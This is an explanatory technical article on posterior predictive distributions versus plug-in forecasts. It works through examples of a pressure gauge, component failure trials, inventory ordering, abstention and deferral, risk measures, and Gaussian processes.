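# Posterior predictive distributions and calibrated uncertainty in automated decisions

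## What a posterior predictive distribution adds to a single estimate

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior predictive distribution is the probability distribution of an outcome not yet observed, given the outcomes already observed. A statistical model has parameters, such as a pump's failure rate, whose values a finite set of data never determines exactly. The posterior predictive distribution averages the model's forecasts over the possible parameter values, giving more weight to those that are more plausible given the data. The common alternative is to pick the single best-fitting value and forecast as if it were the true one.

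A posterior predictive distribution and a forecast based on a single estimate are often similar near the middle of the range, but they can differ greatly on rare outcomes, especially when data are scarce. This matters for automated systems because many must keep the chance of a harmful event below a limit, and harmful events are usually rare.

### From prior to prediction

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown parameter θ before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each candidate value of θ. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data:

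p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) p(θ)

A point estimate is a single value for θ with no statement of its uncertainty. The best known is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed data were most probable. A plug-in prediction puts one such value into the model and uses the result as the forecast. The posterior predictive distribution keeps the whole posterior:

p(y_new | data) = ∫ p(y_new | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

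Here y_new is the future outcome, and p(y_new | θ) is the forecast that someone who knew θ would make. The posterior, p(θ | data), weights each forecast by how well that value of θ fits both the prior and the data, and the integral adds up the weighted forecasts. One can approximate the posterior predictive distribution by drawing a value of θ from the posterior, drawing an outcome from the model with that θ, and repeating this many times to collect a sample of outcomes.

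The formula assumes that past data bear on the new outcome only through θ, so the new case has to come from the same process as the old ones.

In their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note that this averaging is often difficult and computationally demanding, so people sometimes keep only the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Statisticians used to call this plug-in approach "estimative", and Hisataka Kuboki warned that it can seriously understate the dispersion of the outcome because it treats the parameter as known.

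### Five readings and a limit of 130

Suppose a gauge on a pressure vessel has given five readings with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the vessel is unsafe above 130. Assume that readings follow a normal distribution. The plug-in prediction treats the sample mean and standard deviation as exactly equal to the true values. The limit is then three standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that the next reading exceeds it is 0.135%, or about 1 in 740.

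Five readings give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The usual noninformative prior is flat in the mean and proportional to 1/σ in the standard deviation σ, so that it favours no particular location or scale. Under that prior, the posterior predictive distribution is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. *Inadmissibility of the best equivariant predictive density in the unknown variance case* (Boisbunon and Maruyama, 2013) gives its general form. For n readings it has n − 1 degrees of freedom, with fewer degrees giving heavier tails, and its scale is the sample standard deviation times √(1 + 1/n). Here there are 4 degrees of freedom and the scale is 10√1.2, or about 10.95. The limit is now 2.74 scale units above the centre, and about 2.6% of the distribution (1 in 38) lies beyond it, about nineteen times the plug-in figure.

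Most of the increase comes from not knowing σ. If an engineer already knew from years of use that σ is 10, only the mean would be uncertain. The predictive distribution would then be normal with variance 100 + 100/5 = 120, and the chance of exceeding the limit would be 0.31%. The prior therefore matters here, and someone who knows the gauge well should not report 2.6%.

The 2.6% is an average of the rates at which the vessel would pass the limit under every mean and standard deviation that could have produced the five readings. The vessel's actual rate may be different. If the true mean and standard deviation are 100 and 10, it is 0.135%. Standard deviations above 15 have a posterior probability of about 22%, but they account for about four-fifths of the 2.6%.

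The gap between the predictive and plug-in forecasts shrinks with more data. With the same mean and standard deviation, the predictive chance is about 0.9% after ten readings, 0.4% after twenty and 0.2% after fifty, while the plug-in figure stays at 0.135%. After a few hundred readings, the choice of forecast would hardly matter for a limit three standard deviations out, provided the normal model is right.

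Averaging over parameters can also lower the estimated risk. If the danger line were 90, so that most readings passed it, the estimated chance of passing it would be 84% under the plug-in prediction and 79% under the posterior predictive distribution. A wider distribution moves probability away from the centre, which can make an event more or less likely depending on where the event lies.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

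The spread of a predictive distribution has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome that would remain even if one knew the parameters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters or model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds in both cases, but only the Swahili question can be settled with available information, such as a dictionary.

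For a numerical outcome, the variance of the predictive distribution is the noise variance, averaged over the posterior, plus the variance of the model's mean forecast across the posterior. For the engineer who knows that σ is 10, these are 100 and 20, for a total of 120. When σ is also unknown, they are 200 and 40, for a total of 240.

It is tempting to call the 200 aleatoric and the 40 epistemic, and much of the machine-learning literature does something similar with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, in place of variance:

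entropy of the predictive distribution = average entropy if θ were known + information the outcome carries about θ

But the labels are not quite right. After fifty readings with the same sample standard deviation, the first term falls from 200 to about 104, although the gauge is as noisy as before. The term is only an estimate of the noise, and with five readings the possibility that σ is large inflates that estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the same point about the entropy formula. With finite data, its terms only estimate how much uncertainty more data would and would not remove, and the estimates can be far out. The paper argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for too many distinct quantities. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers,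 adds that the two groups mean different things by "the model". In machine learning the word usually refers to the trained model or its class of functions, so epistemic uncertainty there tends to mean uncertainty about the parameters after training.

Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on what information the forecaster has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap on one feature, as if by chance, but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. If a user asks "Who won the race?", some of the uncertainty about the answer comes from not knowing which race the user means, and a clarifying question would remove it without any retraining. The paper scores this part separately from the rest of the aleatoric uncertainty.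 On 1,971 questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous, this score ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one about 66% of the time with a small Gemma model. The undivided aleatoric score did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce is a good rule of thumb, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that it cannot hold in general, because the data must be of a kind that bears on the unknown. The proof constructs a case in which the outcome is not random once a hidden fact is known. No amount of data from the system's ordinary operation reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it completely. A gauge with a fixed but unknown offset is similar. A thousand more readings would give a more precise average but no information about the offset, which one comparison with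 a reference instrument would reveal.

### No failures in twenty trials

In the second worked example, each trial has only two possible outcomes. A component has gone through 20 trials without a failure, and θ is its failure rate. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0/20 = 0, and using it for prediction gives any future failure a probability of zero. Adding a standard error does not help, because the usual formula, √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), also gives zero. Lancaster University's course notes, *Bayesian statistics*, illustrate the same problem with a goalkeeper who saves five penalties out of five and claims that he can save any number.

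A uniform prior treats all failure rates θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After 20 trials without a failure, the posterior density is 21(1 − θ)²⁰, which is highest at zero and falls quickly. Its mean, 1/22 or about 4.5%, is the predictive probability that the next trial fails. This probability is sensitive to the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 1/42, which is about half as much but still above zero.

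For a single yes/no outcome, the predictive distribution is just one probability. If the predictive probability of failure is 1/22, someone who knew for certain that the failure rate was 1/22 would make the same forecast for the next trial. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known. The predictive probability of heads is 1/2 for both, because integrating over the possible biases averages out the epistemic uncertainty. So far, the Bayesian calculation has only produced a better point estimate.

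The difference appears when one asks about several trials together. Over the next 50 trials the forecasts are:

| Forecast | Expected failures | No failures | Ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, rate 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Plug-in, rate 1/22 | 2.3 | 9.8% | 0.007% |
| Posterior predictive, uniform prior | 2.3 | 29.6% | 2.2% |

The last two rows have the same average, but the posterior predictive distribution gives three times the chance of no failures and about 300 times the chance of ten or more. This is because all 50 trials share one unknown rate, which makes failures cluster. If the rate is low, nearly all the trials succeed, and if it is high, many fail. The chance that trial 21 fails is 1/22, but if it does fail, the chance for trial 22 rises to 2/23, because the failure is evidence that the component is worse than it seemed. With the rate fixed at 1/22, the chance for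 trial 22 stays at 1/22 even if trial 21 fails.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives an example with two agents predicting coin tosses. One is sure that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The other thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both put the probability of tails on the next toss at 1/3, so no test that uses only one toss from each fresh coin could tell them apart. But the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1 in 3.

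*The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, scored methods on single predictions and on ten made jointly. After tuning, most of the Bayesian methods did not significantly outperform one ordinary network on single predictions, but the methods differed clearly on joint predictions. A company that puts the same component into fifty machines needs accurate joint predictions, and a method's accuracy on single predictions is weak evidence that it will provide them.

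### Origins

The figure 1/22 comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. With a uniform prior, the probability of success on the next trial after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace used the rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added a caveat, ignored by critics who mocked the calculation, that the answer would be very different for someone who understood what makes the sun rise.

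The statistician John Aitchison made the first general comparison of predictive and plug-in forecasts in 1975. He measured the quality of a forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is the average, over outcomes drawn from the truth, of the logarithm of the true density divided by the forecast density. It is zero for a perfect forecast and grows when outcomes occur that the forecast made improbable. Brown, George and Xu (2008) restate his two results in *Admissible predictive density estimation*. First, if the parameter comes from the prior, and the prior is proper (it integrates to 1), no forecast has a lower average divergence than the posterior predictive distribution. Second, for a normal outcome with unknown mean and known variance, the predictive distribution under a flat prior has a lower average divergence than the maximum-likelihood plug-in, whatever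 the true mean. The second result is more striking because it does not require the prior to be correct.

The proof is short in one dimension. With n observations, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the plug-in forecast is 1/(2n). The predictive distribution has the same centre but a variance larger by the factor 1 + 1/n, and its expected divergence is ½ log(1 + 1/n). This is always smaller, because log(1 + u) is less than u for every positive u. The difference is modest. With five observations, the expected divergence is 0.100 for the plug-in forecast and 0.091 for the predictive distribution. Yet in the gauge example with σ known, the same small widening more than doubled the chance of passing 130. Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over all outcomes, and most outcomes fall near the middle, so a small improvement in divergence can accompany a large change in a tail probability.

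The theorem does not make the flat prior the best choice. Brown and colleagues describe later work by Fumiyasu Komaki showing that in three or more dimensions, another prior, which pulls estimates toward a central point, does better for every true mean. Boisbunon and Maruyama found that when the variance is also unknown, the Student-t forecast can be beaten even in one dimension. Their proof for one dimension covers samples of two, and they conjecture that the result holds for larger samples. In both settings, the better forecast is another Bayesian predictive distribution. Brown and colleagues proved that when the variance is known, every forecast that cannot be uniformly improved on is a Bayesian predictive distribution, if one allows priors that do not integrate to 1.

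The choice of measure matters more. If the divergence is reversed, so that it averages over outcomes drawn from the forecast instead of the truth, the best Bayesian forecast for a normal outcome with known variance is a plug-in density. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) derives this for a family of such problems. The reversed measure penalizes an overly narrow forecast only lightly, because it gives little weight to the outcomes the forecast left out. Those outcomes matter most for safety, which is a good reason to prefer Aitchison's direction.

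Seymour Geisser, an American statistician, made a broader case for prediction in a 1971 paper and a 1993 book. He thought statistics should focus on observable quantities, and he called parameters "artificial constructs", a phrase that *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) quotes from his 1975 work. Bruno de Finetti had made a similar argument earlier. In *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (Christensen and Johnson, 2008), an interview recorded weeks before his death, Geisser recalled that the 1971 paper met with little interest because people cared about "parametric inference, period". He preferred predictions because they either come true or do not, and then "you will know exactly where you stand". Philip Dawid, another statistician of this school, similarly says in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that statements about observables can be tested. For example, we can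 check a prediction that the pressure gauge's sixth reading will be above 130, but we can never observe the gauge's true mean.

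## How a predictive distribution is turned into an action

A forecast of the gauge's next reading does not settle whether to keep the pressure vessel running, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. Decision theory expresses these costs as a loss function ℓ(a, y), the cost of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, averaging over outcomes drawn from the posterior predictive distribution:

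a* = the action a that minimizes ∫ ℓ(a, y_new) p(y_new | data) dy_new

Some authors instead maximize the average of a utility function, which is a loss with its sign reversed. Either way, statisticians call the resulting action Bayes optimal. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses that the term is subjective. The action is best given the forecast and the loss function, but it can still be bad if the forecast is wrong. Whether a system's probabilities are reliable enough to act on depends on their calibration.

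### Stopping when harm is likely enough

Suppose that stopping the vessel incurs a loss of 1 and exceeding the limit of 130 incurs a loss of 100. If the probability of exceeding the limit is p, continuing has an expected loss of 100p, so the system should stop when p is above 1%. After the five readings, p is 0.135% under the plug-in prediction. The expected loss from continuing is then 0.135, so a system that uses this prediction continues. Under the posterior predictive distribution, p is 2.6% and the expected loss is 2.6, so a system that uses it stops.

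The engineer who already knows that σ is 10 has a predictive probability of 0.31% and would also continue. So would an engineer with ten readings that have the same mean and standard deviation, whose predictive probability is about 0.9%. The decision to stop comes from having only five readings and no other knowledge of the noise. Stopping may well be unnecessary. If the true mean and standard deviation are 100 and 10, the loss from stopping is 0.865 higher than the average loss from continuing.

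If harm is L times as bad as stopping, a system stops when its predicted probability of harm exceeds 1/L. The two systems act differently only when L is between about 38 and 740. Below that range both continue, and above it both stop.

Doctors face the same choice when a treatment has side effects. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, show that a doctor who maximizes expected utility should treat when the posterior mean of the patient's risk is at least H/(H + B). Here H is the harm of treating someone who did not need it, and B is the benefit of treating someone who did. A threshold of 2% means the benefit is 49 times the harm.

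Most clinical prediction models put the best-fitting coefficients into a logistic formula, which turns a patient's characteristics into a probability. Averaging over the plausible coefficients instead would generally move probabilities toward one half, because the formula is curved. This would raise low risks and could put a patient's risk above a low decision threshold.

To measure the effect on decisions, Sadatsafavi and Riley used records of 40,830 heart-attack patients from a clinical trial. They repeatedly fitted models of 30-day mortality to samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients and scored them on the rest by net benefit, which is the benefit of needed treatments minus the harm of unneeded ones. At a 2% threshold, the plug-in model would have needed about 327 patients with the Jeffreys prior, or about 520 with a flat prior, to match the posterior mean from 250 patients. The posterior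 mean's advantage had mostly gone by 1,000 patients, where the plug-in model with the Jeffreys prior needed only 1,132. With the flat prior and small samples, the posterior mean led to better decisions even though its mean squared error was higher.

### Ordering when shortage and surplus cost different amounts

In the newsvendor problem, a seller must choose how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand. The seller loses u in profit for each paper short of demand and o for each paper left unsold. Francis Edgeworth studied a problem of this kind in 1888, asking how much cash a bank should hold to cover withdrawals.

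The solution comes from considering one more paper. If the seller already has q papers, another one saves u when demand is above q and wastes o when it is not. It is worth adding as long as u × P(demand > q) is greater than o × P(demand ≤ q). The best q is where the two are equal:

P(demand ≤ q) = u / (u + o)

The best order is therefore a quantile of the predictive distribution. If shortage and surplus cost the same, it is the median.

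Suppose a hospital has five days of demand records for a perishable blood product, with the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 10 as the gauge readings. If a missing unit costs 99 times as much as a wasted one, the hospital should order the 99% quantile of predicted demand, which is 123 units under the plug-in prediction and 141 under the posterior predictive distribution. Under the posterior predictive distribution, the expected cost of ordering 123 units is about 82 times the cost of a wasted unit, compared with 57 times for ordering 141.

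The plug-in order is meant to fall short of demand on 1% of days. But if one repeatedly sampled five days from any normal distribution and ordered 2.33 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, demand on the next day would exceed the order about 5% of the time. This holds for any true mean and standard deviation, so the plug-in order falls short too often whether or not one accepts the prior. If ordering one unit too many cost as much as ordering one too few, this problem would disappear, because both forecasts have a median of 100 and would lead to the same order.

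### Abstaining and handing over to a person

A classifier may also be allowed to abstain. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to do so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for abstaining. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when p is at most 1 − c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule doesn't require a full set of accurate probabilities. With c = 0.2, a system only has to determine which class is the most probable and whether its probability is above 80%, so it doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%.

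Errors in the estimated probabilities matter near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when these probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A plug-in prediction can rule out abstention entirely. A system that took the component's failure rate to be zero after 20 trials without a failure would never abstain, however small the loss from abstaining. With the predictive probability of 1/22, it would abstain whenever that loss was less than 4.5% of the loss from an error.

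If a person takes over the case, the loss from abstaining depends on how good that person's decision is. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the extended rule is to hand the case over when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of asking. The rule also works for numerical predictions. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), where the loss is squared error, consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

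The person's reliability is uncertain too, and it can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If these were an expert's chances of being right on a particular case, a model that was 78% sure should hand the case over in the early morning but decide it alone in the late morning. Mou and colleagues trained a network to make this choice using the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. In tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it did better than a system that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. One difficulty is that the system finds out whether the expert was right only on the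 cases it hands over.

### When a single number is enough

Some loss functions make most of the predictive distribution irrelevant. The simplest is squared error, (a − y)². If the predictive distribution has mean m, the expected loss of reporting a is

E[(a − y)²] = (a − m)² + Var(y)

Under squared error, the expected loss from reporting a value a is the variance of the predictive distribution plus (a − m)², where m is the distribution's mean. The variance does not depend on a, so the best report is m, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that the variance is the expected loss that remains after making the best report.

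The mean m is also enough when utility is linear in the outcome y, meaning that for any given action a, each extra unit of y changes the utility by the same amount. The utility is then α(a) + β(a)y, and its expected value is α(a) + β(a)m. For example, if each component failure costs a fixed sum, a company budgeting for the next 50 trials needs only the expected number of failures.

The number has to be the mean of the predictive distribution. Under the maximum-likelihood plug-in, the expected number of failures in those 50 trials is zero, so the company would set nothing aside. For a yes/no outcome, where y is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, every loss function is linear in y, and the mean of y is the probability of harm. The decision to stop the vessel therefore also needs only one number, the predictive probability of passing 130. The mean reading of 100 is not enough, because the loss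 jumps at the limit.

The third case is linear-quadratic control, in which a controller steers a system over many steps. The next state is a linear function of the current state, the control and random noise, and the loss is quadratic in the states and controls. Economists call the main result certainty equivalence, a term from Herbert Simon's 1956 paper. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions the best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* explains that this justifies solving such problems in two steps. One first finds the best plan for a known future, then replaces the unknown values with forecasts.

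A single step shows why this works. Let the state be x, the control u and the noise w, with mean m, and let the cost be (x + u + w)² + ru². The expected cost is

(x + u + m)² + Var(w) + ru²

which is lowest at u = −(x + m)/(1 + r). More noise raises the cost, but it does not change the best control.

Certainty equivalence fails if the effect of the control is uncertain. Suppose the state is 10, the next state is 10 + bu, where u is the control, and the cost is the square of the next state. If b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the expected cost is (10 + u)² + 0.25u². A controller that treats b as exactly 1 chooses u = −10, with an expected cost of 25. The best choice is u = −8, with an expected cost of 20, because a smaller control reduces the variance of the next state. If the form of the model may be wrong, however, a decision maker who wants a robust rule can still separate forecasting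 from optimization and change only the forecasts, according to Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*.

Outside these cases, acting on the mean can lead to a much larger expected loss. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which an outcome is −1 with probability 1 − ε and 1/ε − 1 with a small probability ε, so its mean is 0. The action must be −1 or +1, and the loss is the distance between the action and the outcome. The expected loss is 1 for −1 and 3 − 4ε for +1, which is nearly three times as much. A decision based only on the mean would treat the two actions as equally good, because both are the same distance from 0.

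Different users of the same forecast may need its mean, a quantile or a tail probability. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) concludes that a forecaster who does not know how people will use a forecast should give them the whole distribution. Its example is a scientist who measures the yield strength of steel without knowing what anyone will build from it.

### Limiting how often and how badly things go wrong

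Expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing 100 like a certain loss of 1. A more cautious decision maker might care about the result an action will achieve with high probability. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) sets out two measures for this. One is the action's value-at-risk at level α, which is the highest utility that the action reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. At a level of 5%, this is the highest utility that the action reaches or exceeds at least 95% of the time.

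Simeone proves that maximizing value-at-risk is equivalent to choosing the action with the best worst case over a well-chosen prediction set, meaning a set of outcomes with total probability at least 1 − α. For any such set, an action does at least as well as its worst case in the set whenever the outcome falls inside, which happens with probability at least 1 − α, so its value-at-risk is at least as high as that worst case. Conversely, the outcomes on which the action does at least as well as its value-at-risk form a valid prediction set, and its worst case in that set is at least the value-at-risk. A system that maximizes value-at-risk could therefore use a well-chosen prediction set instead of the full distribution and achieve the same value-at-risk.

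However, the set has to suit the decision. In the vessel example, stopping has a utility of −1, and continuing has a utility of 0 below the limit and −100 above it. Readings below 130 have a predictive probability of 97.4%, so they form a valid 95% set, and continuing has a utility of 0 for every reading in it. The usual central 95% interval runs from 69.6 to 130.4 and includes a few readings above the limit, so a system that plans for the worst case in that interval would stop. Both sets give valid guarantees, but only the first leads to the action with the highest value-at-risk, which here is continuing.

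This also shows a weakness of value-at-risk as a safety measure. At a level of 5%, it is unaffected by a 2.6% chance of harm, so the system would continue even if exceeding the limit had a utility of −1,000,000. Conditional value-at-risk, the second measure, is the average utility over the worst α of cases. For continuing, the worst 5% consists of the 2.6% above the limit and 2.4% below it, with an average utility of about −52. This is far worse than the −1 for stopping, so a system using this measure would stop. If the loss of utility from exceeding the limit grew, the measure would fall in proportion.

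Simeone shows that conditional value-at-risk can also be written as a worst case, the lowest expected utility under any distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its original probability. When α is 5%, the worst case multiplies the probability of harm by 20, from 2.6% to 52%, and the expected utility is again −52.

With the plug-in probability of 0.135%, the conditional value-at-risk of continuing is −2.7, so the plug-in system would stop too. Extra caution can make up for an overconfident forecast, but not reliably. If exceeding the limit cost 30 instead of 100, the conditional value-at-risk would be −0.8 with the plug-in prediction and −15.6 with the predictive distribution. The plug-in system would then continue.

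### Out-of-sample disappointment

A system that chooses an action usually also estimates how well the action will do. Simeone uses the term "out-of-sample disappointment" for the probability, over repeated draws of the data, that the action's true expected utility is lower than the estimate. If the action is fixed and its utility is estimated by averaging over past cases, the central limit theorem implies that the estimate will be too high about half the time once the sample is large. Adding more data then reduces the size of the error without making overestimates less frequent.

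For rare harms and small samples, the figure can be much worse than one half. A component with a true failure rate of 1% has an 82% chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure, which would make its estimated failure rate zero. The problem also grows when a system picks the best-looking of many actions.

One remedy is to plan for the worst distribution in a set around the observed frequencies. If the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, the worst-case value will overstate the action's true expected utility at most 5% of the time. Simeone gives a formula for the size of the set that needs no prior and no model of the process. In the component example, with two possible outcomes and 20 observations, the set includes failure rates up to 33%. An exact calculation lowers that limit to about 14%, which is still three times the predictive probability of 4.5%.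 When data are scarce, a guarantee with so few assumptions can be too cautious to be useful.

The posterior predictive distribution instead gives an expected utility that is correct on average if the model and prior are right, even for an action chosen by looking at the data. This expected utility is not a lower bound. Under the uniform prior, there is a 38% chance that the component's true failure rate is above the predicted 1/22. Simeone notes that a plug-in estimate such as maximum likelihood ignores uncertainty about the parameters, so the chosen action again tends to do worse than expected.

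### Repeated decisions and decisions to gather data

A single decision that minimizes expected loss does not depend on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Averaging the loss over the predictive distribution gives the same result as computing the expected loss for each parameter value and then averaging over the posterior. Someone betting on a single toss should therefore accept the same odds for the fair coin and the unknown coin.

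When the loss depends on several outcomes that share an unknown cause, choosing an action can require a joint forecast of those outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* gives the example of a service that recommends two films out of four to a new user, who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first film is almost certain to please one type and displease the other, and the second does the reverse. The third and fourth each please one type with probability 73% and the other with probability 50%. The user is almost sure to like one of the first two, but has a more than 10% chance of liking neither the third nor the fourth. Separate forecasts would still rank the third and fourth higher, because each has a 62% chance of pleasing the user, against 50% for each of the first two. The service needs a joint forecast to calculate the chance that the user will like at least one film in a pair.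 The paper proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint forecast loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximation from the exact joint forecast.

When an agent chooses repeatedly, an early action can also provide information for later ones. In another example from the same paper, an agent chooses repeatedly among K options. All but one give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability each time. The remaining option either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent considers both equally likely. The forecast for the next reward is the same for every option, so an agent with only these forecasts has no reason to try that option first, even though a single try would reveal which reward it always gives. Over 100 rounds, an agent that tries it first and keeps it only if it gives 1 has an expected total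 reward of 74.75, compared with 50 for choosing at random.

The same reasoning gives the value of collecting more data. The value of an experiment is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the average expected loss of the best action after seeing the result. Suppose a component's failure causes a loss of 100 and using a safe substitute causes a loss of 4. After 20 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives the component an expected loss of 100/22, or about 4.5, so the substitute is better. If ten more trials are run, there is a 21/31 chance that all ten succeed, which would lower the component's expected loss to 100/32, or about 3.1, and make it the better choice. The trials are therefore worth about 0.59 for each later use. Someone certain that the failure rate was 1/22 would also choose the substitute today, but the trials would be worth nothing to them because no result could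 change their decision.

Splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts can also suggest which kind of data to collect. *JUCAL* (2026) says that predictions should reflect the total uncertainty, but that a large epistemic part favours collecting more labelled examples, while a large aleatoric part favours measuring more features of each case. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) uses the split to decide whether to seek more training data or another type of measurement after a system rejects one of its own predictions.

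Such splits are only estimates, but a rough one can still help. In the experiments reported in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, choosing new examples by how much information their outcomes were expected to give about the parameters worked better than choosing those with the most uncertain predictions. Yet the information score was the less accurate guide to how much predictive uncertainty would eventually fall. The paper suggests that the score works because it better tracks what the next few observations will reveal about the parameters, which is what matters when a system collects data a little at a time.

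## How the distribution is computed and what approximations lose

In the vessel example, the decision to stop depended on a predictive probability of 2.6%, which comes from an exact formula. Most models have no such formula, so people approximate the posterior and often lose accuracy in the tails. For the same five readings, two standard approximations put the chance of passing 130 at 1.4% and 0.56%. A system that stops the vessel when the chance is above 1% would keep it running if it used the lower figure.

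### Exact formulas

A prior is conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, so that the data only change a few numbers. For a component's failure rate θ, the conjugate prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). After f failures in n trials, the posterior is a beta distribution with a + f in place of a and b + n − f in place of b. The predictive probability that the next trial fails is

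(a + f) / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior has a = b = 1 and the Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2, which give the earlier figures of 1/22 and 1/42. In effect, a and b are failures and successes counted before the test began.

The Student-t forecast for the gauge is another exact formula. Such formulas need only a few summary numbers from the data and have no approximation error, but they exist for only a few models. If the failure rate depends on temperature through a logistic curve, for example, the forecast has no simple exact formula.

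### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a much more flexible model that still has exact formulas. It is a prior over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar, and σ_f sets how far the function typically strays from its average. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, use this kernel to predict how a robot's state will change. If the prior mean is zero and the observed outputs y have noise variance σ_n², the function's value at a new input has

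mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

variance = k** − k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k*

K holds the covariances among the observed inputs, k* holds those between the new input and each observed one, k** is the prior variance at the new input, and I is the identity matrix. To forecast a noisy reading instead of the function itself, one adds σ_n² to the variance.

The variance at a new input is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the data. Far from the data, the entries of k* approach zero, so the reduction is small. With a single observation and σ_f = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ_n² = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the observed input, 0.64 one unit away and 0.98 two units away, which is almost the prior value of 1. Deisenroth and colleagues contrast this with a single fitted function, whose predictions outside the data are essentially arbitrary but are made with full confidence.

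The outputs y do not appear in the variance formula, so with fixed settings, a Gaussian process gives the same variance whether the readings match its earlier forecasts or fall far from them. The slowest step is inverting the n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³, so twice the data takes about eight times as long.

### Overconfidence from fitted settings

These formulas are exact only if the hyperparameters ℓ, σ_f and σ_n are known. In practice, people usually choose the values with the highest marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data after averaging over functions. Predicting with these values is again a plug-in method, with the hyperparameters in place of the gauge's mean and standard deviation. In the one-observation example, the variance two units from the observation falls from 0.98 to 0.37 when ℓ changes from 1 to 3, so too long a length-scale makes the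 model overconfident far from the data. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) shows that too short a length-scale makes the predictive intervals too wide between data points.

*Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (Lalchand and Rasmussen, 2019) applies the earlier split of the predictive variance to hyperparameters. Fixing the hyperparameters at a single setting removes the variance of the mean forecast across plausible settings and replaces the average forecast variance with the variance at that setting.

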